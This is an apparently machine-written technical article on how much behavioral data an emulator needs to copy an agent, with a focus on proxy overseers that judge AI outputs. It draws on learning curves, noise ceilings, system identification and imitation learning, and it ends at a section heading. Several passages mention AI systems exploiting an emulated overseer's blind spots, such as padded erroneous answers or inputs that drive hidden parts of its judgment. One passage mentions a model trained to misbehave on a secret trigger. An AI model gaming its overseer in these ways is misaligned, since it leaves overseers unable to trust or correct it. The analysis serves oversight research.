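# How much behavioral data it takes to emulate another agent's responses

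## What it means to emulate an agent and how fidelity is measured

An emulator is a model trained on records of an agent's behavior to respond to new inputs as that agent would. The agent it copies, called the target agent, may be a person, an animal or another AI model. Neuroscientists build emulators when they train a model to predict how a monkey's neuron will respond to a new image. Survey researchers build them when they have a language model fill in a questionnaire as a particular person would. AI developers build them when they train a reward model, which scores a system's outputs in place of human raters. All of them need to know how many records to collect and when more records stop improving the copy.

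Agents rarely respond the same way every time. A reviewer who approves a change to a program on Monday might reject the same change on Thursday. It therefore makes sense to describe the target agent as a probability distribution, P(y | x, h), which gives the probability of response y given input x and history h. The history is anything earlier that affects the response, such as the previous turns of a conversation. The emulator is an estimate of that distribution, Q(y | x, h), fitted to recorded inputs, histories and responses. Fidelity is how closely the emulator's responses match the target agent's, on stated inputs and by a stated measure. A fidelity figure means little without the inputs and the measure, since the same emulator can match a reviewer on 95% of routine changes and 60% of unusual ones.

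Much of the interest in emulators concerns overseers, the people or models that judge an AI system's outputs or actions. Human judgment is slow and costly, and AI systems now produce more than people can review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *READY or Not* (2026) traces the idea of supervision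 as a costly, budgeted resource to research on scalable oversight, which studies how to make limited human oversight more effective. A proxy overseer, meaning an emulator used in place of the overseer it was trained on, would relieve the shortage if its fidelity were high enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that human review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds capacity, but also that handing the judgment to an AI reintroduces the risk of error that the judgment was supposed to contain.

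### Four things an emulator might have to match

The easiest goal is to match a population's average. Asking about 1,070 randomly chosen people one yes-or-no question is enough to estimate the share who say yes to within three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Those answers contain almost no information about any one respondent, but an emulator can score fairly well on individuals by always giving the most common answer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that this method matched 59.3% of individual responses to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, when it used the sample's most common answers.

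To match one individual, the emulator needs records that distinguish that person from everyone else, and the choice of measure starts to matter. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scores the same emulators in two ways. The first is closeness, which divides the average gap between the person's answer and the emulator's by the width of the answer scale and subtracts the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the emulator answers 6, closeness is 0.833. The second is the correlation between human and emulated answers across people. Suppose half of a group answers 4 and half answers 6, and the emulators all answer 5. Closeness is again 0.833, but the emulated answers give no information about who answered 4 and who answered 6. Emulators that match individuals well can still misrepresent the group, because, as Park and colleagues point out, simulations can predict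 each person well and still understate how much people differ.

Matching whole sequences of actions is harder still. If the target agent always acts the same way in the same situation, an emulator that picks the right action 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets through an episode of 100 actions without a mistake only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires cutting the error per action from 1% to about 0.1%. Assuming independent errors is probably generous, because one wrong action can put the emulator in a situation that the target never reached and the records don't cover.

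Fidelity can also be measured by an emulator's largest error on any input, since an emulator that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong on some inputs. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows that the number of queries needed to guarantee a small error on every input grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions and the number of layers. This holds even when the target is a neural network of known architecture and the learner may choose which inputs to query and receives exact answers. For a network with 15 inputs, seven layers and modest bounds on its weights, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. Achieving a small average error takes far fewer samples, and the number grows only polynomially with the input dimension.

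The gap between average and worst-case error also appears in small cases. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable and got an average error of 0.0028 and a worst error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. Their theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every network in the class, and knowing the target's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For example, m samples exactly determine a one-variable polynomial of degree below m. Whether an overseer's judgments have such helpful structure is an empirical question. It matters for proxy overseers because training an AI system to score well with a proxy favors the outputs that the proxy scores too highly.

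### The learning curve

A learning curve plots fidelity, or error, against the amount of training data. A common formula for the error is

L(n) = c + A n^(-a)

Here n is the number of records, L(n) is the error on new inputs after training on them, and c is the value that the error approaches as n grows. The remaining term, A n^(-a), is the reducible error, where A sets its size and a sets how fast it shrinks. The formula leaves out the very start of the curve. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes a small-data region where the model does little better than guess, before the error begins to follow a power law and eventually levels off.

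Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/a) times as many records. For example, suppose an emulator trained on 1,000 judgments has an error of 30% and the floor is 10%. The reducible error is 20 points, and halving it brings the total error to 20%.

| Exponent a | Increase in data needed to halve the reducible error | Judgments needed, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 4,000 |
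| 0.25 | 16 times | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 1,024,000 |

If each judgment takes an overseer five minutes, 4,000 judgments take about eight weeks of full-time work, and about a million take more than 40 years. The tenfold cut in error that the 100-action episode required takes even more data. With no floor on the error, it takes 100 times the data when a is 0.5 and ten billion times when a is 0.1.

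The exponent therefore has a large effect on cost. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that error typically falls as n^(-1/2) or n^(-1) for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, but he also constructs a simple model whose error can fall as n^(-β) for any positive β. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used fitted curves to project how much data several fields would need to reach a target error, and language needed the most because its exponents were poorer. The exponent also depends on the model. In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) fitted curves for five models that infer from scalp recordings which movement a volunteer is imagining. On one dataset, the exponent for adding more volunteers ranged from 0.08 to 0.87 across the models.

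The fitted floors also differed. Four of the five models had a floor of zero on that dataset and the fifth had a floor of 1.25, although the volunteers and their recordings were the same. So c is not a reliable measure of how noisy the target is. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes the floor as a mixture of Bayes error (the error that remains even for an ideal predictor) and other causes such as mislabeled examples. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) adds the available data and the mismatch between the task a model first trained on and the task that tests it. Finding how much of the floor comes from the target agent requires a separate measurement.

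### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest score any emulator could reach, given that the target agent's responses to the same input vary. For example, an overseer might answer yes or no and give its usual answer 90% of the time on every input. An emulator that always gives the usual answer matches the overseer 90% of the time, and no emulator can do better. An emulator that samples with the same 90% and 10% odds matches only 82% of the time, because both give the usual answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both give the unusual one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The overseer agrees with itself at the same 82% rate when an input is repeated.

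Many studies divide an emulator's score by the target's self-agreement. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), for example, restates an accuracy of 71.7% as about 87.7% of people's own test–retest benchmark. In the example above, the emulator that always gives the usual answer scores 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%. The result exceeds 100% because self-agreement is lower than the ceiling, not because the emulator is more like the overseer than the overseer is.

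A score of exactly 100% can also mislead. The sampling emulator gets this score by reproducing the overseer's distribution perfectly. But a consistent emulator that gets the overseer's usual answer wrong on one input in ten also scores 100%, since it matches 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of fresh answers. Used as a proxy overseer, it would give the wrong verdict on the same tenth of inputs every time.

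Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labeled items at random according to the same rule, which is equivalent to one annotator labeling everything twice. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average agreement of 0.67 with them on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1, while they reached only 0.58 with each other. The model fell below the annotators' agreement when they were highly consistent, followed the same rule, and used a second variable that was hidden from the model, in the setting where that variable mattered most.

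An overseer's self-agreement does not determine how accurate an emulator can be. A second overseer might be perfectly consistent on 64% of inputs and choose at random between two answers on the other 36%. Its self-agreement would also be 82% (0.64 + 0.18), but the best possible emulator would match it only 82% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. To tell the two overseers apart, a researcher has to repeat the same inputs several times and look at how the inconsistency is spread across them.

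Measurement noise also limits correlations. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) defines the noise ceiling as the highest correlation any model could achieve with the measurements, and shows that a model reaches it by predicting the average response to each input. The ceiling equals the square root of reliability, the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from real differences between inputs. If two equally noisy sets of measurements correlate at 0.64, reliability is 0.64 and the ceiling is 0.80. Dividing a perfect model's correlation of 0.80 by the reliability instead of the ceiling would give a score of 125%.

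Even with the correct formulas, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from limited data. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports scores above one in some small regions of the brain, where chance pushed the model's correlation past the estimated maximum. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that common estimators also systematically set the ceiling too low when repeated trials differ from one another, as they do when each trial comes from a different person. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they advise reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. For an emulator that matches 80% of answers from an overseer with 82% self-agreement, the interval would run from 80% to 98%.

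What counts as noise also depends on what the records contain. Maier and colleagues define the reproducible part of a response as its expected value given the conditions during a trial, and treat the rest as noise. If the code reviewer is stricter late in the day, that strictness looks random when the records don't include times. Including the times makes part of it predictable, which raises the ceiling.

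Scoring an emulator by how often its answers match the overseer's favors emulators that leave out the overseer's rarer responses. Logarithmic loss is more suitable when the aim is to reproduce the whole distribution. It penalizes an emulator according to how little probability it gave to the response that occurred. If the overseer gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, an emulator that assigns those probabilities gets the lowest expected loss. One that assigns 100% and 0% gets an infinite loss the first time the rarer answer appears.

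### Why a learning curve stops rising

Saturation means that the curve has flattened because fidelity has reached the noise ceiling. With the first overseer above, an emulator might match 80% of answers after 1,000 records and 89% after 10,000, then level off at 90%. More records of the same kind cannot help, because the remaining mismatches come from the overseer's own inconsistency.

A plateau is a flattening below the ceiling. Suppose the overseer phones the programmer before deciding on difficult changes, and the records leave out the calls. The emulator might stop improving at 84% however many decisions it sees, until somebody records what the programmer said. Limited model capacity can have the same effect. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) describes how, at a fixed model size, adding data helps at first and then stops helping. The paper uses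 the word "saturate" for this, which is common usage for any flattening. Mauricio and colleagues also write that one of their datasets saturates at about 65 volunteers, but they do not compare the curve with a noise ceiling, so it could be a plateau or true saturation. A researcher at a plateau should look for missing information or try a larger model, while one at saturation can stop collecting data.

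Distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in the training records, may not show up on the learning curve at all. Suppose the long answers in an overseer's records happened to be the careful ones, and the emulator learned to approve long answers. On held-out answers from the same records, it matches the overseer 90% of the time, which is the ceiling. An AI system then begins to produce long answers padded with errors, which the overseer would reject and the emulator approves. Another 100,000 records from the old source would leave the curve flat without correcting the emulator, whereas a few hundred judgments of padded answers might correct it.

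## Results from system identification: when input and output records determine a system

System identification, the branch of control engineering that estimates a dynamical system from records of its inputs and outputs, has precise results about which inputs a record must contain to determine the system. Most target agents are dynamical systems in the loose sense that their responses depend on an internal state as well as the current input. The theorems cover much simpler systems, so their sample sizes don't carry over to people or language models. Their negative results still apply, because records that can't determine a simple system also can't determine a target from a larger class that includes that system.

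### Least squares and excitation

The standard model is linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers that summarizes everything in the past that matters for the future. The input u(t) is a list of m numbers, and w(t) is random noise. The researcher wants to recover the matrices A and B, which stay the same over time. For a code reviewer, x(t) might hold her current strictness and her trust in the programmer, and u(t) might hold the features of the code change she is reviewing.

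Least squares picks the matrices F and G that make the one-step predictions F x(t) + G u(t) as close as possible to the recorded x(t+1), measured by the sum of squared errors. The simplest case has one unknown coefficient b, which links a feature z to a response y = b z + w. The estimate of b is the sum of z × y over all records divided by the sum of z². Substituting b z + w for y shows that the estimate misses b by the sum of z × w divided by the sum of z². With N records, noise of standard deviation σ and a feature of typical size s, the top of that fraction is about σ s √N, because independent errors partly cancel. The bottom is N s². So

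error ≈ σ / (s √N), or N ≈ σ² / (s² × error²)

This is a learning curve with an exponent of 0.5. With several features, the same formula holds for every direction (weighted combination of the features). The estimate is worst in the direction where the recorded inputs vary least. A record has good excitation when its inputs vary widely in every direction that affects the response.

Suppose the reviewer responds to the number of lines changed and the number of files touched, and these nearly always rise and fall together. Ordinary changes reveal their combined effect, but only changes with many lines in few files, or few lines in many files, can separate the two effects. With noise of 1 and a target error of 0.1, separating them takes about 100 observations if the spread in the separating direction is 1, about a million if it is 0.01, and is impossible with any number of observations if it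 is zero.

Ordinary test data would not reveal the problem. After 100 observations with a spread of 0.01 in the separating direction, the coefficient for that direction is off by about 10. This error shifts the prediction by only 0.1 for a typical change, which lies 0.01 out in that direction, but by 10 for a change that lies 1 unit out.

Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, give the corresponding result for a system with n states when noise reaches every state directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, least squares recovers A to within an error ε if

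N ≥ c × (σ² / λ) × (1 / ε²) × (n log(n/δ) + a term for how much the excitation grows over the record)

where c is a constant and λ measures how strongly the inputs and the noise together move the state in its least-excited direction. The number of samples grows only polynomially with n, so large systems of this kind remain affordable.

The amount of data needed depends on ε and λ whatever estimator is used. In *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, Jedra and Proutiere (2019) calculate how long a record must be to distinguish the true system from a slightly different one. For a one-number system with no memory, noise of 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 107 observations. If the system instead carries its whole state forward at every step, the bound drops to 16, because past noise accumulates in the state and moves it over a wider range, which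 supplies excitation. Noise that affects only the measurements doesn't supply excitation.

### How long a noise-free record must be

Without noise, an exact formula gives the required length of a record. It comes from a 2005 result by Willems and colleagues, now known as Willems' fundamental lemma. In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) state the lemma for a linear system with n states and m inputs, where the researcher sees the inputs and outputs but not the state. The system must be controllable, meaning suitable inputs can steer the state anywhere.

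An input record is persistently exciting of order k if no fixed linear relation holds across all its windows of k successive inputs. Equivalently, if these overlapping windows are written as the columns of a matrix, the rows of that matrix are linearly independent. A constant input fails at order 2 and above because each value equals the one before it.

Let L be the length of the sequences that the researcher wants to reproduce. If the input is persistently exciting of order n + L, the weighted sums of the recorded windows of length L are exactly the input-output sequences of that length that the system can produce. The researcher can then predict the system's response using the record in place of a model. To do so, the researcher finds weights for which the weighted sum matches the first n steps of a new sequence and the inputs planned after them, then applies the same weights to the recorded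 outputs.

The minimum length follows from counting. The matrix has m(n + L) rows and T − (n + L) + 1 columns, and its rows can be independent only if it has at least as many columns as rows. Therefore

T ≥ (m + 1)(L + n) − 1

For a system with one input and four states, it takes 2 × 14 − 1 = 27 steps of data to determine the sequences of length 10. With ten inputs, it takes 153.

A record shorter than the formula requires can sometimes determine a system's behavior. Shakouri and colleagues give a two-state system for which three steps are enough, although the formula requires five. But a researcher who doesn't yet know the system cannot count on this. For any input that falls short of order n + L, Shakouri and colleagues construct a controllable system and a starting state whose record leaves part of the behavior undetermined. Such failures also occur outside specially constructed systems.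 *A note on input signal generators* (2026) considers a single input whose order is at least L but below L + n, and finds that, generically, some starting state makes the record uninformative. If the order is below L, every starting state makes the record uninformative.

Records of human overseers usually come in many short pieces, such as separate conversations or reviews. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) shows that several short records can replace one long record, but they need more steps in total. In its example, one record needs at least 14 steps, while five records need at least 30 in total, because a record of T steps contains only T − 4 windows of five steps. Short records work better when the system is unstable, since the values in a long record can grow until they are useless for computation.

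Small random errors, or noise, break the exact linear relations between inputs and outputs, so a noisy matrix of windows usually makes every sequence look possible. Kiani and Lagoa (2026), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma with Large Noisy Fragmented Dataset*, recover the relations by averaging over many runs and searching for the noise level that best explains the result. They simulated a system with three states and two inputs, using 10,000 runs of 30 steps each, or 300,000 steps in total. The noise-free formula gives 14 steps for the same system and window length. They did not look for the smallest number of runs that would work, so this gap does not measure how much extra data noise requires, but it does show that the noise-free minimum is a poor guide to practice. Their method also requires that the number of states be known in advance and that the noise be independent from one step to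 the next.

### Linear systems that need exponentially many samples

The polynomial bound above assumed that noise reaches every state directly. Tsiamis and Pappas show that systems can be hard to identify when it doesn't. Their examples are chains in which an input or noise enters at one end and each state moves only the next. If each link passes on half of the signal, ten links reduce it to about a thousandth. By the formula for N, a thousandth of the spread requires about a million times as much data.

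Their lower bound has the same form. For any identification method, the worst system in their class with n states requires

N ≥ (4^(n−3) / 3ε²) × log(1/δ)

Each additional state multiplies the bound by four, so ten multiply it by about a million. The class excludes systems that are nearly impossible to control. If it included systems with arbitrarily weak links, the worst case would have no finite bound.

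The researcher can avoid this exponential growth in the required data by shortening the chain, but not by designing better inputs, unless the inputs' strength can also grow exponentially with the chain's length. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the difficulty depends on how many steps the excitation takes to reach the most distant state, and that the required data is polynomial in n when this number stays small. In their simulations, the required data grew exponentially with the chain's length when only the last state received an input, but polynomially when every second state received one. With a human overseer, the comparable step would be to ask her about an intermediate judgment, such as how far she trusts the programmer, instead of waiting for it to show in her approvals.

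These bounds apply to recovering A, which is harder than predicting ordinary behavior. A link that carries almost no signal has almost no effect on ordinary responses, so an emulator can miss it and still predict those responses well. The link matters if an AI system finds inputs that strongly drive the hidden part of the chain.

### How much choosing the inputs helps

Researchers who can choose a system's inputs can design them to test what they don't yet know. How much data this saves depends on what is unknown. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) analyzes the case of a researcher who wants to find the true system in a finite list of candidates. In one example, the only open question is whether a single link has strength 0.1 or 0.2. If the system has just one input, random inputs work as well as any others. If it has nine more inputs that are unrelated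 to the link, random inputs spread their power evenly over all ten, so only a tenth of it helps answer the question, while a designed input puts all its power into the useful one.

Their simulations follow the same pattern. Designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random ones when the four candidates differed in two specific links. The advantage shrank considerably when they replaced the alternatives with 20 systems generated at random around the true one, because the candidates now differed in all directions. Carefully chosen questions should therefore save a lot of an overseer's time if her judgments are well understood apart from a few disputed kinds of case, but much less if little is known about her.

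The best input depends on the system being identified, which the researcher doesn't yet know. In *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, Ito and Proutiere (2026) start with random inputs, form a rough estimate, and then use it to decide how to distribute the remaining input power. They use only inputs that average zero given everything observed so far. Within that restriction, and for small target errors, the method needs no more data than the theoretical minimum, up to constant factors. In a four-state simulation that began with 850 random steps, the method's error by step 25,000 closely matched that of inputs designed with full knowledge of the system.

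Knowing that the true system is on a short list of candidates greatly reduces the data needed to identify it. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2024), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set*, give two conditions that together guarantee the right choice. The data required by the first grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For a three-state system and 95% confidence, going from 10 alternatives to 10,000 about doubles that requirement. The second requires the inputs and noise to excite the system in the directions where the candidates differ, so ruling out a single near-duplicate of the true system can take more data than ruling out thousands of obviously different ones.

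Prior knowledge of people might help an emulator in a similar way. A language model trained on many human judgments starts with some information about how reviewers tend to differ. But the guarantee applies only if the true system is on the list, and nobody can check this for a particular person.

### Nonlinear systems

A person's response to a doubled input is rarely double the response. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, study systems of the form

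x(t+1) = Θ φ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

where φ is a known list of nonlinear functions and the matrix Θ is unknown. Earlier work had found a system of this kind, built from straight-line pieces, that random inputs could not identify. Musavi and colleagues prove that random inputs are enough when the functions in φ are real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes each of them near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify. The error again falls as 1/√T, where T is the length of the record. The proof also requires a stable system, bounded noise and inputs, and distributions that are not purely discrete.

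Analytic functions help because they cannot be constant over one region and then change elsewhere, so any region the state visits contains some trace of every term. In one counterexample, a non-analytic term is zero until the state passes 4, but the inputs and noise can never push the state past 3. No record, however long, contains information about that term. The term is infinitely differentiable, so smoothness alone is not sufficient.

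The distinction matters less in practice than in theory. Suppose the flat term is replaced with a steep S-shaped curve centered at 4, which is analytic. With a steepness of 20, the curve's value at 3 is about two billionths. By the least-squares formula, estimating its coefficient to within 0.1 under noise of 1 would take more than 10^19 observations. Musavi and colleagues give no explicit formulas for the constants in their bound, and such constants can be this large. If an overseer is lenient about everything except signs of sabotage, and her records contain no such signs, the same problem arises whether or not her response is analytic.

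The choice of random inputs can also prevent identification. In another of their counterexamples, the input affects the system through its sine, and the random inputs take only the values π and −π, which both have a sine of zero. The inputs vary widely, but this variation doesn't affect the response. For the same reason, thousands of differently worded questions can provide too little information to emulate an agent if the differences in wording don't affect its responses.

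### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a limited number of internal states. Each input symbol moves it from one state to another, and the state determines its output. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) proved that an experimenter who feeds such a machine a finite number of inputs and watches the outputs cannot single it out among all possible machines, because some larger machine would have given the same outputs and would behave differently later. The experimenter therefore needs a limit on the number of states. In a machine with n states, any two states that differ in behavior can be told apart by some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs.

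Even with a limit on the number of states, the experiment can take an extremely long time. Moore's example works like a combination lock, which opens only after one sequence of inputs. A lock with 21 states and two buttons has a combination of 20 presses, so there are about a million sequences to try. Until someone enters the right one, the lock behaves exactly like a machine that never opens.

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) showed that a second kind of question removes this difficulty. Her algorithm, L*, learns an automaton that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query asks whether a complete proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer includes a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

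L* keeps a table whose rows are strings that lead to different states and whose columns are endings that tell those states apart. Suppose the target accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so these lead to different states. It also accepts "11", which behaves like the empty string on the tests so far. The learner then correctly proposes a machine with two states. When a proposal is wrong, the counterexample reveals at least one state missing from the table. A target with n states therefore takes at most n equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample. For the combination lock, the first counterexample reveals the combination.

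No human overseer can inspect a complete emulator and produce an input on which it errs. Angluin's substitute is to test each proposed emulator on random inputs. If an emulator is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will expose at least one error about 95% of the time. However, this guarantee covers only inputs like the tested ones. A model of the lock that never opens would pass almost any random test, because it is wrong on only about one in a million 20-press sequences. A related remedy in imitation learning is to ask the expert about the situations the learner itself reaches.

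Learners who only receive examples and cannot ask questions have a different difficulty, which is finding an automaton that fits the examples. There are fewer than e^991 automata with 100 states and two input symbols, so by a standard counting argument, about 99,000 random examples are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that any automaton of this size that fits them all is at least 99% accurate. But Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given examples is NP-hard, and Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that even coming within a polynomial factor of the smallest size is NP-hard.

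*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) shows that, if certain problems behind public-key cryptography are hard, no program can efficiently learn all automata from examples, even if it predicts with something other than an automaton, such as a neural network. The problems are inverting the RSA encryption function, recognizing quadratic residues (numbers that are squares in a certain modular arithmetic) and factoring Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4). Anyone with a public key can encrypt messages to produce unlimited pairs of coded and original messages. A program that learned from these pairs to predict the original even slightly better than chance would break the code. Kearns and Valiant showed that modestly sized automata can decode messages supplied in a suitably expanded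 form, so a program that efficiently learned all automata from examples would also break the code.

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. No efficient way to factor on ordinary computers is publicly known, but Shor's 1994 algorithm would break all three assumptions on a sufficiently large quantum computer. A break would remove this argument that passive learning is hard, but it wouldn't provide a way to learn. The NP-hardness results would still hold because they don't depend on cryptography.

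These are also worst-case results. Freund, Kearns and colleagues showed in 1993 that automata with arbitrary connections but randomly assigned outputs can be learned efficiently from one long random walk, without the learner choosing any inputs. The hard cases hide their structure as a cipher does, and there is no particular reason to expect a code reviewer's behavior to be hidden in that way. But an AI model trained to misbehave only on a secret trigger is much closer to the combination lock.

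### What human and language-model targets change

Nearly all of these results assume that the system's dynamics don't change. A language model with frozen weights meets this assumption, at least until its developer updates it. People learn, tire and change their minds, so old records describe them less accurately over time. Suppose an overseer's strictness drifts by a random 0.01 per judgment and each judgment carries noise of 1. Averaging more judgments reduces the noise but brings in less relevant ones. The best simple average covers about the last 170 judgments and has an error of about 0.11, and including older judgments increases that error.

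The formulas for record length and the method of Kiani and Lagoa also require knowing the system's order, the number n of its states. No one knows this number for a person, and Moore's argument shows that behavior alone cannot establish it. For a language model the number is finite but too large to be useful, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and an input length of 1,000 pieces can receive 10^5000 different inputs. Emulating a person or a language model therefore requires assuming that similar situations produce similar responses, and the emulator's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs depends on that assumption.

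Independent noise is the easiest of these assumptions to satisfy with a language model, because a researcher can sample the same input again in a fresh conversation. A person's deviations, however, persist from one judgment to the next. If successive deviations correlate at 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further judgment, 1,000 judgments contain about as much information on an overseer's average strictness as 53 independent ones.

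Noise does more harm when it is correlated with the inputs. Suppose a reviewer approves more readily when she is tired, and also passes difficult changes to a colleague on those days. Her records then make easy changes look more acceptable to her than they are. In the least-squares formula, the products z × w no longer cancel, and their sum grows as fast as the sum of z² in the denominator, so a longer record doesn't shrink the error. Assigning changes to her at random would remove this error, because her tiredness could no longer affect which changes she sees.

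## Results from imitation learning: how many demonstrations a copy needs

An agent that acts over many steps partly determines its own inputs, unlike the systems studied in system identification, so an emulator's mistakes can lead it into situations its records don't cover. Imitation learning, the study of how to copy behavior from demonstrations, has theorems about how much data is enough to limit this problem. These theorems apply to any list of candidate policies, including neural networks.

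The basic unit is an episode, a run of H successive actions, where H is the horizon. For a code reviewer, an episode might be one review, in which she opens files, runs tests, asks questions and approves or rejects the change. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. Researchers in this field call the target agent the expert, even if its judgment is poor. Behavior cloning is supervised training to predict the expert's action from its situation.

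In the theorems, an emulator's score is usually based on reward. Each episode earns a total reward between 0 and R, and the emulator never sees this total. The reward lost to imperfect copying is the expert's average total minus the emulator's. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that an emulator picks the wrong action on a fraction ε of steps when a researcher tests it on situations from the expert's own episodes. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by step h is at most hε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

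ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) = ε H(H + 1) / 2

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this is about 5 wrong steps per episode, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later situations. With 1,000 steps it is about 500, or half the episode.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell made this argument in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the worst case can occur even in an environment with only three states. They also give the matching data requirement. If Π is the list of candidate policies, |Π| is its length and n is the number of recorded episodes, the error rate per step is of order log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The reward lost is then of order

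R × H × log(|Π|/δ) / n

When R equals H, keeping the loss below a fixed level takes a number of episodes that grows with the square of the horizon.

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses the cause of the problem. The emulator acts, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The researcher adds these answers to the training data, retrains the emulator and repeats the process. If the emulator skips a test and ends up in a situation that never arises in the reviewer's own reviews, her answers provide examples of how to recover.

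The error rate ε is now measured on the situations the emulator meets, so it makes about εH mistakes per episode. Each mistake reduces the reward by at most μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The total reward lost is of order μ × H × log|Π| / n. If the reviewer can always run the skipped test later, μ is small and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon H. If one wrong action can delete a production database, μ may be as large as R, and the bound is no better than for behavior cloning.

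### The log-loss bound

Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth without asking the expert anything if it minimizes log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded steps. Language models already train on this objective when they learn to predict the next piece of text.

The proof treats each episode as a single observation. The probability of an episode under a policy π is

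P(s1) × π(a1 | s1) × P(s2 | s1, a1) × π(a2 | s2) × …

The P terms depend only on the environment, so they are the same for every candidate policy. The policy with the lowest log loss therefore makes the recorded episodes most likely, and statisticians call it the maximum likelihood estimate.

The next step is to measure how far a candidate is from the expert. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible episodes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never produce the same episode.

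Suppose a wrong candidate is at squared distance d from the expert. For one episode drawn from the expert, the average of √(q/p) is 1 − d/2. For n independent episodes, the average of the product is (1 − d/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nd/2). The chance that the wrong candidate fits the records at least as well as the expert's true policy can't exceed this number. With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate at least that far away wins is at most |Π| × e^(−nd/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for d gives

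squared distance ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon doesn't appear, because the argument never splits an episode into steps.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the probability that the emulator acts differently from her at least once in an episode is at most four times the squared distance. This probability is the same whether the expert or the emulator is acting, since both meet the same situations until their first disagreement. The emulator loses at most R in an episode with a disagreement and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss of reward is at most 4R times the squared distance, with no further factor of H. When R equals H, this bound grows linearly with the horizon, as it does for DAgger in favorable cases.

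For example, suppose there are 2^1000 candidate policies, and the researcher wants a squared distance of 0.01 with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 2^1000 / 0.05 is about 696. Multiplying by the constant of 2 and dividing by 0.01 shows that the guarantee requires about 139,000 episodes. If the policy being copied is that of a deterministic reviewer, the emulator would then disagree with her in at most 4% of reviews. At one hour per review, she would need about 70 years of full-time work to produce the records.

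### How prior knowledge saves data

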